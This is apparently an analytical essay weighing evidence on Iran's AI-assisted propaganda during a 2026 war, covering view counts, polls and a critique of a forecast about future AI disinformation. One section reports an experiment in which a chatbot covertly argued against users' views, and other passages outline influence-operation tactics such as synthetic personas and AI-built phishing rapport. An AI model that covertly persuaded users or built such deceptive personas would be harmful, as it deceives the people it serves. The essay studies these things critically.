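Brandt gives no source for her 900 million figure, so nobody can check which accounts it covers. She also reports 22 million likes and 76 million shares, but she has probably swapped the two numbers, because people usually like posts far more often than they share them. ISD's two networks, for example, drew about 16 million likes and 3.5 million reposts. Brandt adds that engagement was more than thirty times that of the previous fifty days. That period began around 9 January, just after Iran had cut off the internet during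 the protests, so officials inside the country may have been posting less than usual.

Cyabra's count covers eight days, although the company later wrote "in under two weeks" in *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*. The count ended on 7 March, the day Explosive Media released its first English Lego cartoon, so the cartoons can have added almost nothing to it. TikTok accounted for 72% of the views. Much of the material was fake battle footage, and a good deal of the content showing American forces being hit was in Spanish.

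Cyabra describes a campaign by tens of thousands of fake accounts, but attributes only 18 million "potential views" to them, about 12% of the total. The other 88% apparently came from accounts it had not identified as fake, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the material "did not spread organically". Cyabra sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to prefer the bigger number. Its second investigation is narrower and easier to interpret. It covers 47 fake accounts that drew over 40 million views by 23 March, mostly with invented scenes of American military funerals, soldiers in distress and grieving children.

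These figures add up to more than two billion, but the total isn't meaningful because the counts overlap and platforms define views differently. ISD and Brandt both counted views on X in March, and Cyabra's first week overlaps with both. One of ISD's networks also reposted Lego clips from Iranian state media. Someone who watched a cartoon on TikTok and then saw an embassy's joke on X could appear in several of the counts, and many times in each. X counts a view when someone scrolls past a post, while TikTok counts one when a video starts to play.

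### Views and people

RRM Canada writes in one place that at least 83 million users viewed the cartoons, and in another that the cartoons had 83 million total views. Both can be true only if nobody watched more than once. If the figure counts views, an average of two per person would mean an audience of 41.5 million people. An average of five, which isn't many for a series with several episodes, would mean 16.6 million.

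The same passage contains a smaller error. RRM Canada says that 4 million of the 83 million views, or 4.38%, came from accounts in Russia or Iran, but 4 million is 4.8% of 83 million. The analysts most likely rounded up from about 3.6 million, which is 4.38%. This doesn't affect their argument, but confusing users with views could double or triple the apparent audience.

The count also seems to leave out X. RRM Canada's chart of views by platform lists only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, although the outlet also posted on X. The number of views was therefore probably higher than 83 million, though the number of people who saw the material could easily have been lower.

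The 200 million estimate is much less useful. RRM Canada went above 83 million because platforms kept removing the videos, and their view counts would have disappeared with them. That is a fair reason to think 83 million is too low, but it doesn't explain the choice of 200 million. If the estimate literally refers to users, about one in forty people on Earth watched an Explosive Media cartoon in March.

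The most important missing number for Lesser's argument is the number of American views. RRM Canada divided the views by location into Iran, Russia and "other", which includes the United States. The published findings of ISD, Cyabra and Brandt don't include an American total either. RRM Canada says that a significant portion of Canadian social media users, including many under 16, likely saw the cartoons, but it infers this from the number of platforms involved and the appeal of toys to children. Americans certainly watched and commented. RTÉ illustrates young Americans' enthusiasm by quoting a TikTok user who was surprised to be getting news from Lego videos.

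RRM Canada also judged that the cartoons were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of 2026. That ranking depends on what counts as an operation. Brandt's figure for Iran's official accounts is more than ten times as large, but those accounts post under their own names. ISD's networks were also larger, but nobody has shown that a government ran them.

### Who helped the cartoons spread

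RRM Canada used the 4.38% to argue that Russian and Iranian state media did little to promote the cartoons after the first day. It doesn't make clear whether the accounts in Russia and Iran were posting the videos or watching them. If they were watching, the figure shows only that most of the audience lived elsewhere, not who promoted the videos to them. If they were posting, the figure could leave out Iran's embassies, whose staff post from cities such as Pretoria and Harare.

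Either way, the data seem to exclude X, where state media were most visible. RT and Iranian state accounts shared the first Lego cartoon there, and the BBC reported in its interview with Mr Explosive that Russian and Iranian state media accounts on X regularly share the videos to millions of followers. These accounts probably helped the cartoons spread early on and kept helping on X. RRM Canada may still be right that the videos no longer needed the help, particularly on TikTok, but the 4.38% figure doesn't establish that.

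ISD's research suggests that X's own software did more than officials to spread pro-Iranian material on that platform. Its analysts found both networks through the "For You" feed, which shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. Most of the accounts had X's paid verification. Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia shared the larger network's posts, as did Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna. But the network didn't need diplomats to get attention from large accounts. Those with more than 50,000 followers reposted, quoted or replied to its posts over 2,000 times in a month.

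China's state media also made propaganda about the war. Associated Press' *China state media turns to AI to tell its story* (2026) describes a five-minute AI animation in the style of a martial arts film, in which a white eagle in regal dress represents the United States. Much of the Chinese material was for people in China. According to DW, a Chinese military post on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, used satellite images to analyse American deployments and drew over 6 million likes.

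Chinese outlets have also publicised the Lego cartoons. In June, *GT investigates* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, discussed the American and Iranian videos together under a photograph of someone watching a Lego-style clip. CGTN interviewed Mr Explosive in November. Both pieces appeared months after the cartoons had taken off. No published evidence shows that Chinese accounts boosted them in March. An account's Chinese name is poor evidence of Chinese involvement, because ISD's larger network included an account called "China News", and every account in that network appeared to be based in West Asia.

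Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the cartoons' views came from bots. Lesser suspected some inflation but had no data, and other researchers found signs of it in different material. ISD noticed that at least five posts asking questions such as "do you stand with Iran" drew more than 1,000 replies each, a possible sign of automation. Cyabra described an account that posted seven videos within a minute on 15 March, apparently all made from one AI prompt, and said fake accounts then filled the comments. Such tactics can attract real viewers, so a video with fake comments may still have a real audience.

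News organisations showed the cartoons to people who don't use TikTok. McNeil's AP story, which Fortune carried, opens with a still of an Iranian man grilling four American aircraft over a campfire like a kebab. None of the view counts includes people who read such articles or watched television reports. But journalists told these people that the cartoons were pro-Iranian propaganda, an explanation that a teenager doesn't get when the cartoons appear in a feed.

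### Why the polls can't settle it

No published poll or experiment appears to have tested whether Iran's Lego videos changed anyone's mind. A similar survey of Donald Trump's AI videos offers a starting point. For *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos*, YouGov asked Americans whether they had seen the videos and then showed them. About 36% said they had already seen the one in which Trump drops sewage on protesters from a fighter jet, and 70% disapproved after watching it. Researchers could ask the same questions about an Iranian cartoon to learn how many Americans had seen it and whether they liked it. To measure persuasion, they would also need a comparison group and a second survey some weeks later.

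A survey could help show whether people believed the fabricated battle pictures. NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index* uses a regular YouGov survey to measure how many Americans believe false claims spreading online. Pollsters could similarly ask whether Iran had sunk the USS Abraham Lincoln. This method would be little use for the cartoons, which make few claims that can be checked.

Many surveys asked about the war itself, and they show that more Americans disapproved of it than approved before the first English-language cartoon came out. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Has public opinion on the US striking Iran shifted*, compared two Ipsos polls for ABC News. Between 28 February and 1 March, 27% approved of the strikes and 43% disapproved. Between 6 and 9 March, the figures were 29% and 43%. Explosive Media released its first English cartoon on 7 March, during the second poll.

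Two Washington Post polls, taken a week apart, found that the share of Americans who wanted the strikes to continue rose from 25% to 34%. The fake battle footage had been circulating since the war began, and almost all of the 145 million views Cyabra reported came between those polls. The rise in support is evidence against the claim that the fakes turned Americans against the war, but it doesn't prove they had no effect, since support might have risen further without them.

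Support for the war fell later, while the cartoons were spreading. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), written for the University of Maryland, reviews American polls from the first two months. In the earliest polls, about four in ten people supported the war. By 20 April, YouGov put support at 31%. The timing is consistent with an effect of propaganda, but also with several other explanations.

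Iranian influence isn't needed to explain many of the objections that Ramsay and Gallagher found. In a CNN poll on the first weekend, 62% said Trump should need Congress's approval for further military action. A week later, 59% told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent threat. By 8 April, 58% thought the administration had done little or no planning for a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Two-thirds expected petrol prices, which they could see for themselves, to get worse.

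Opposing the war also did not mean siding with Iran. In a Fox News poll from the first days of the war, 61% said Iran was a real threat to American security. The cartoons presented Iran as the winner, but when YouGov asked who was winning a month after they began appearing, 17% said Iran, 34% said the United States, and 34% said neither. The cartoons may have raised the share who said Iran, but most Americans had not accepted their main claim.

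Trump, the favourite target of the Iranian material, didn't lose much approval either. His average rating was 41% just before the war and 39% on 7 April, and it then stayed flat for several months. The two-point drop spans March, when RRM Canada counted its 83 million views, but the same period also included the war itself and higher fuel prices.

According to Raw Story's *Stunning poll reveals what Americans think of Trump's Iran war*, a March survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that a majority of Americans thought Trump had attacked Iran at least partly to distract from the Epstein scandal. Iranian propagandists were spreading the same idea, but the poll doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. The Epstein files had been an American controversy since long before the war, so the propagandists may have been repeating what many Americans already suspected.

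Comparing users of different platforms doesn't help much in judging whether the material changed minds. *Media Consumption and Views on the Iran War* (Toufanian and Harty, 2026) found that daily TikTok users largely opposed the war, while daily X users were more likely to support it. The difference is more likely to come from the platforms attracting different people than from the Lego cartoons, which did best on TikTok. Crediting the cartoons with TikTok users' opposition would also imply that the billion views ISD counted on X made people more favourable to bombing Iran.

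Wide reach doesn't show that content changed minds. *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*, from IBTimes UK, reports that the White House's own war content drew billions of impressions, yet a CBS News and YouGov poll from March found that Americans disapproved of the military action by 60% to 40%. Iran's videos were popular too, but that is no more evidence that they caused the disapproval than the White House's impressions are evidence that its videos did.

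### Experiments with chatbots

Researchers have tested AI persuasion properly in conversations with chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, conducted for Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

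Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the control chat. In the first, they beat untrained people by 8.2 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

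When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared after about four and a half months. The human persuaders showed no lasting effect, so the AI did better than they did, but an effect measured minutes after a conversation is weak evidence of what people will think by the next election.

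Those participants had also agreed to have a persuasive conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

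For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point shift might be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the right one. On a fuller three-question scale, the covert effect was small and barely statistically significant.

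The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Politics rarely came up, and the war in Iran was discussed in 0.7% of conversations. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, so a lack of openings was not the only problem. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

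Some of the gap between 1 and 21 probably comes from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people might have seen a covert remark weeks before the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had had a chance to make such a remark within the previous day, the covert effect was about three times as large as it was overall, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that effects fade.

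### From chatbots to cartoons

A Lego video lacks most of what made the chatbots persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A two-minute rap can fit few claims, and it can't respond to a viewer who disagrees.

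Political advertising is a closer comparison, and its effects are small. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on earlier chatbot research, estimates that political advertising realistically shifts people's votes by less than one percentage point.

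Cartoons could do better than advertisements, because people choose to watch them, send them to friends and replay the songs. People can also come across a plastic Trump in a TikTok feed without having to start a conversation about Iran, the obstacle that defeated the covert chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, for influence on a mass audience, the number of people reached can matter more than the strength of each message. But the chatbot experiments used subjects on which, unlike the war, many people have no firm opinion. In July, AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* reported that 61% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats thought the war worthwhile. That left few Democrats to be persuaded by cartoons that appeal to people who already dislike Trump.

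A result from Hackenburg and colleagues is modest evidence against Lesser's belief that stories persuade better than facts. In most of the human conversations they studied, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. The evidence is modest because an anecdote about British policy typed by a stranger is not much like a musical cartoon about a war.

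Even a real effect would be hard to see in national polls. Suppose 41.5 million people watched the cartoons in March, all of them American adults, and the videos turned one in a hundred against the war. That would be 415,000 people, or less than 0.2% of American adults, while the Ipsos poll of early March had a margin of error of 3.4 points.

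## The Cipher Brief's forecast of future disinformation

While Lesser described what Iran was already doing, The Cipher Brief's *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, an opinion article by an outside contributor, treats the war as a preview of the next five years. The article mentions the 15 March video in which Netanyahu held up his hands, and it appeared on the site's Iran page by 8 April, so the author wrote it during the heaviest fighting.

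The author doesn't think Iran is the most sophisticated user of disinformation, but calls it "the most instructive" because it has a working system and is using it in a live war. The author writes that Iran wants to make people question everything, and that "the goal is never to make people believe the lie."

The author gives no evidence for that claim about Iran's motives and soon contradicts it by warning that "You cannot deter an adversary whose population believes you are losing." Iranians who believe that have accepted a particular story. Similarly, Iranian state media's 2025 picture of a downed F-35 could reassure viewers only if they believed it.

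### What Iran can already do

The author lists five capabilities under the acronym SPEAR: speed, proxies, encryption, amplification and relativism.

The Cipher Brief argues that a false image takes minutes to make and days to rebut, so Iran's version only has to prevail for the first 24 hours. It claims, for example, that fakes about the USS Abraham Lincoln drew millions of views before US Central Command had drafted a denial. CSIS also reports that AI footage of Iranian missiles destroying American and Israeli targets spread within hours of the first strikes. But one post about the carrier reached millions even though Central Command denied the claim by 1 March, so slow denials may be only part of the problem.

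Proxies are groups that spread Iran's message for it. The author names the Houthis' media, which falsely claimed in 2024 to have hit another American carrier, and says such networks have "no visible link to Tehran". That is a poor description of the Houthis, whom Lesser called "an Iranian proxy" in his RFE/RL interview. Iran benefits because it doesn't have to answer for what they publish, even though the alliance is well known.

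The Cipher Brief says encryption lets propagandists put fake battle footage into WhatsApp and Telegram, where it "bypasses platform moderation entirely". This may be true of private WhatsApp chats, though outsiders can't see how much of the footage spreads that way. It isn't true of Telegram's public channels, which anyone can read and Telegram sometimes closes. FDD found the organisers of the fake Israeli accounts on one such channel.

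There is better evidence for amplification, which means attaching Iran's message to causes and quarrels it didn't start. Cline (2026) notes how quickly Iranian propagandists used the controversy over a picture of Trump as a healer. Iranian diplomatic accounts answered Trump's image of himself as Jesus with a video of Jesus slapping him, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). Posts that seemed designed to worsen divisions spread best on Bluesky, but they made up only 23% of those CSIS studied, so Iran's supporters did not rely mainly on this technique there.

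The author uses "relativism" to mean the erosion of trust in truth, including the liar's dividend. This erosion can hurt Iran too. In January, Iranian state media aired an AI-generated video of government supporters lining a huge flag. Recorded Future reports that during the war, people dismissed real photographs of pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI-generated.

### Ten predictions and how to test them

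A second acronym, AIMS, describes future disinformation and stands for automation, individualisation, multiplication and self-optimisation. The author makes ten predictions but assigns only some of them to these headings, so the table groups the rest by subject. The author sets no thresholds for the predictions, so the last column gives one reasonable test for each group.

| Heading | Predictions | What would count as fulfilment |
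|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI agents that produce fake battle footage within minutes; AI-built personas with a year of history; AI agents that form relationships online | Software does this in a real campaign with little human help, and platforms' usual checks miss it |
| Individual targeting | Cloned voices on WhatsApp; deepfakes made for one person; arguments fitted to each person's beliefs | Many people receive such messages and find them more convincing than general ones |
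| Multiplication | Entire AI-made news outlets; thousands of conflicting explanations at once; content on a blockchain that nobody can take down | The material reaches a large real audience and survives attempts to remove it |
| Self-improvement | Systems that keep adjusting their timing, targets and distribution | Software measures the response and changes the campaign without waiting for a person |

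The best general check on the forecast is Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published about four months later, in August. Every covert network it describes used generative AI in some form. Meta says AI-made content was until recently an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators and is now close to standard. But a single AI-generated profile picture was enough for a network to count, so the finding shows that AI use is common but not how heavily the networks relied on it.

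### Automation

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a multi-step task on its own. Meta had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by hostile actors, but it did find several networks experimenting with automated production and distribution. The one it describes in most detail is the commercial operation in Israel, whose software wrote comments rather than generating battle footage.

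No published evidence shows Iran running an AI agent that makes war footage. The fake Evin Prison video comes closest to footage that appears before anyone has confirmed the event, but Fittarelli and colleagues traced it to a network working against Iran's government.

Iran has come closer to the prediction about personas, with its invented Americans and Scots. The author expects long histories to remove the signals that platforms use to detect fake accounts, but investigators still found the Iranian ones.

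Two Russian networks show how such operations could develop. One staffed a fictitious think tank, the International Burke Institute, with what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", characters whose AI-made photographs, videos and biographies all match. The network spent about $6,400 on advertisements. Its Pages had about 200 followers, and so did its Instagram accounts. The other network created Facebook Pages months before Hungary's election, posted ordinary news on some of them, and then renamed them all at the same time.

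Operators may not need AI to get accounts with a history. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and thinks they were probably being stockpiled for later use. Meta covers them in its chapter on fraud, and nothing connects them to Iran, but a propagandist could buy similar aged accounts instead of waiting a year.

The evidence that Iran uses AI to build relationships with targets comes from hacking. According to Recorded Future, Google reported that an Iranian group gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply. Google calls the method "rapport-building phishing" because the hackers hold a believable conversation before they send anything harmful. People still ran the operation, and they wanted to get into accounts rather than change opinions. The technique could also serve propaganda, but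 nobody has documented Iran using it that way.

### Individual targeting

The Cipher Brief's forecast describes a scenario in which fake casualty reports in the voices of trusted leaders pass from friend to friend on WhatsApp. The closest known case is much smaller. Filterbaan, a digital rights group, reported voice messages that impersonated a senior executive of Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster opposed to the government. Recorded Future reproduces a WhatsApp conversation in which someone used an AI voice to approach an Iranian activist. It treats the case as part of Iran's phishing, and the message was meant to lure one person.

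The author describes deepfakes that use a local dialect and include places the recipient knows. No Iranian deepfake of this kind has been documented. Handala's threats to American Marines were personal, but they were not deepfakes.

The chatbot experiments give some support to the prediction about tailored persuasion, but mainly for conversations that people have agreed to have.

### Multiplication

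Iran has already built fake news outlets and invented journalists, but not an entire AI-made media system. The closest example in Meta's report is a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria that targeted people in ten countries and promoted support for Ukraine's military. It ran news websites in the languages of those countries, used AI to write unique articles, and gave its made-up reporters social media accounts. It had about 500 followers on Instagram.

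The author expects the cost of entry to fall to almost nothing, so that small groups can shape opinion worldwide with "No limits". Content has certainly become cheaper to make, but that doesn't guarantee an audience. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on advertisements and had 184,200 followers on its Pages. It ran local-looking Pages for African countries and used patriotic posts to build a following before adding politics. The Burke Institute network used elaborate AI characters and had almost no followers, although the comparison is imperfect because the two networks addressed different audiences.

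Iran's wartime output fits the word "flooding" better than it fits the rest of the prediction. According to Recorded Future, Cyabra's research suggests that hundreds of videos of American military funerals and distressed soldiers came from only two or three AI prompts. Those videos all showed Americans suffering in a failing war, whereas the author predicts thousands of conflicting explanations that leave people unable to agree on what happened.

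The blockchain prediction is the weakest of the ten. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold at once, so no single company or court can easily delete an entry. That could make a video file very hard to destroy, but platforms can still remove the video from the feeds and search results where people find it, along with links to it. Iran's propagandists also have an easier solution, which is to move. Handala and Explosive Media carried on elsewhere after removals, and a blockchain would not have gained them any viewers.

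### Self-improvement

Iranian propagandists learn from the news and from their audience, as their quick use of the healer picture shows. But people seem to be doing this learning, as no investigator has described an Iranian system that measures reactions and rewrites its own campaign.

Russia has a manual version of what The Cipher Brief predicts. ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation, worked with a public relations firm to place flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, on American pay-to-publish websites. Meta found that the network surveyed Americans at the same time on whether they viewed him positively. The operation would fulfil the prediction if software read the answers and chose the next article.

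Social media companies already supply part of such a system. X's "For You" feed tests which posts hold people's attention and shows the successful ones, including pro-Iranian posts, to more users. An operator can benefit from this feed without having any learning software of his own.

The record by December 2026 supports the forecast's general direction more than the claim that the next stage will be a "step-change". That fits Recorded Future's view that AI sped up what Iran could already do. The forecast still has more than four years to run, though, and AI agents are improving quickly.

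### Whether Iran has an "architecture"

An architecture implies that somebody designed the parts to work together. Other analysts use similar language. Soumya Awasthi, an Indian security researcher writing for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes a "coherent, real-time information warfare doctrine". Her examples include a Lego video, a clip of Trump as a Teletubby, and genuine footage of a military spokesman telling Trump he is fired. These all draw on American pop culture, but they are not evidence of a common plan. ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute, considers Iran's campaign a step beyond Russia's use of influence operations in Ukraine.

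Cline is more doubtful. He asks whether Iran has an overall strategy or is going after "targets of opportunity", and considers the lack of an answer a potential weakness in its campaign. The agencies' separate chains of command and the number of outsiders making fakes for money or attention give him some reason for doubt.

The strongest evidence for a connected system is an account called Attack Alarm, which posed as an Israeli missile-warning service in June 2025 and began openly promoting Iran after 28 February. Recorded Future found that it repackages claims from three hacking groups, including Handala, which US officials tie to the intelligence ministry, and Cyber Isnaad Front, which Recorded Future links to the Revolutionary Guards. This connects hackers linked to different agencies with propaganda aimed at Israelis, but it doesn't show that the agencies worked together, because anyone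 can repost a public claim.

*When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, a separate opinion article on The Cipher Brief, has the same difficulty. It calls "coordinated architecture" one of Iran's innovations, then argues that Iran, Russia and China can amplify one another without central coordination. The second, more modest description fits the evidence better, because Iran has capable organisations with shared habits and allies who repeat their material. To show that these groups follow a common design, investigators would need to find orders, budgets or staff that link them.

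### Whether fact-checking still matters

The Cipher Brief predicts, without supporting data, that fact-checking "becomes structurally irrelevant" once AI can produce battle footage in minutes. Corrections did often arrive after a fake had reached millions, but late corrections can still help. Der Spiegel removed pictures that were very likely AI-made, so later readers didn't see them there. The Cipher Brief also relies on fact-checkers' work, since they identified the burning Lincoln as a fake.

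Meta's other main finding, that detection by behaviour still works, conflicts with the claim that early detection will become nearly impossible. Better AI text doesn't hide how accounts connect and post, and Meta says these signals are hard to mask completely. It also says forensic analysis could still identify AI video in most of the cases it reviewed.

This is good evidence about the networks Meta caught, but not about any it missed. *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an article on The Cipher Brief, quotes the Israeli researcher Danny Citrinowicz, who said in January that nobody could "systematically identify AI-driven influence campaigns". It also notes that Meta's Oversight Board found the company's deepfake detection "not robust or comprehensive enough" for armed conflicts.

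Meta was judging how well it finds accounts that work together under false names, which it does fairly well, while the board was criticising how it finds fake content. Investigators who look for coordinated behaviour would miss a real person who shares fake content showing a burning ship under his own name. Many of the war's fakes probably spread through such people, so Meta's success against covert networks is limited reassurance that it can catch those fakes.

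### How much deepfakes matter

At an FDD event in May, Lesser said that the "deepfake apocalypse" had not happened. He considers storytelling more important than forgery, but he also said at the event that in information warfare "AI is not overhyped". A week later he told RFE/RL that people should verify any video of a strike before believing it.

Much of this is compatible with the forecast. Lesser was describing the years up to May 2026, and the author the next five. Both think Iran does well when it attaches itself to causes people already support. The two effects could plausibly reinforce each other, because someone who no longer trusts any picture of the war may fall back on the story that suits their politics, but nobody has tested this on material from this war.

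They disagree about what is causing harm now. According to the forecast, Iran's goal is to make people doubt all evidence, and it uses fakes to do so. The best research cited for this view is a 2025 study in the American Political Science Review, which the other Cipher Brief article summarises. It found that politicians facing a scandal gained support when they falsely called the reports misinformation. The study dealt mostly with written reports, and the article acknowledges that extending the result to images is speculation. The study also measured support for politicians, which does not show that a public has given up on knowing the truth.

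Counting fakes doesn't settle the disagreement either. According to the same article, the fact-checking network EDMO concluded that the twelve-day war was the first major conflict in which AI produced more misinformation than older methods did. Small Wars Journal (2026) draws on an Israeli study of 592 fact-checks from that war, by 50 organisations in 23 countries, but emphasises how easy it is to put genuine footage in a false context. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, and they may be more likely to check a striking AI video than an old clip with a new caption. Neither source shows which kind of falsehood people believed.

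The difference matters most for what governments should do. The forecast calls for constant "red-team" testing, in which defenders play the attacker to find their own weaknesses. *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* recommends provenance systems, which record where a picture came from and how it has been changed. Such a record could help a photographer prove that a picture of the graves in Minab is real, but it would be no use against a Lego cartoon.
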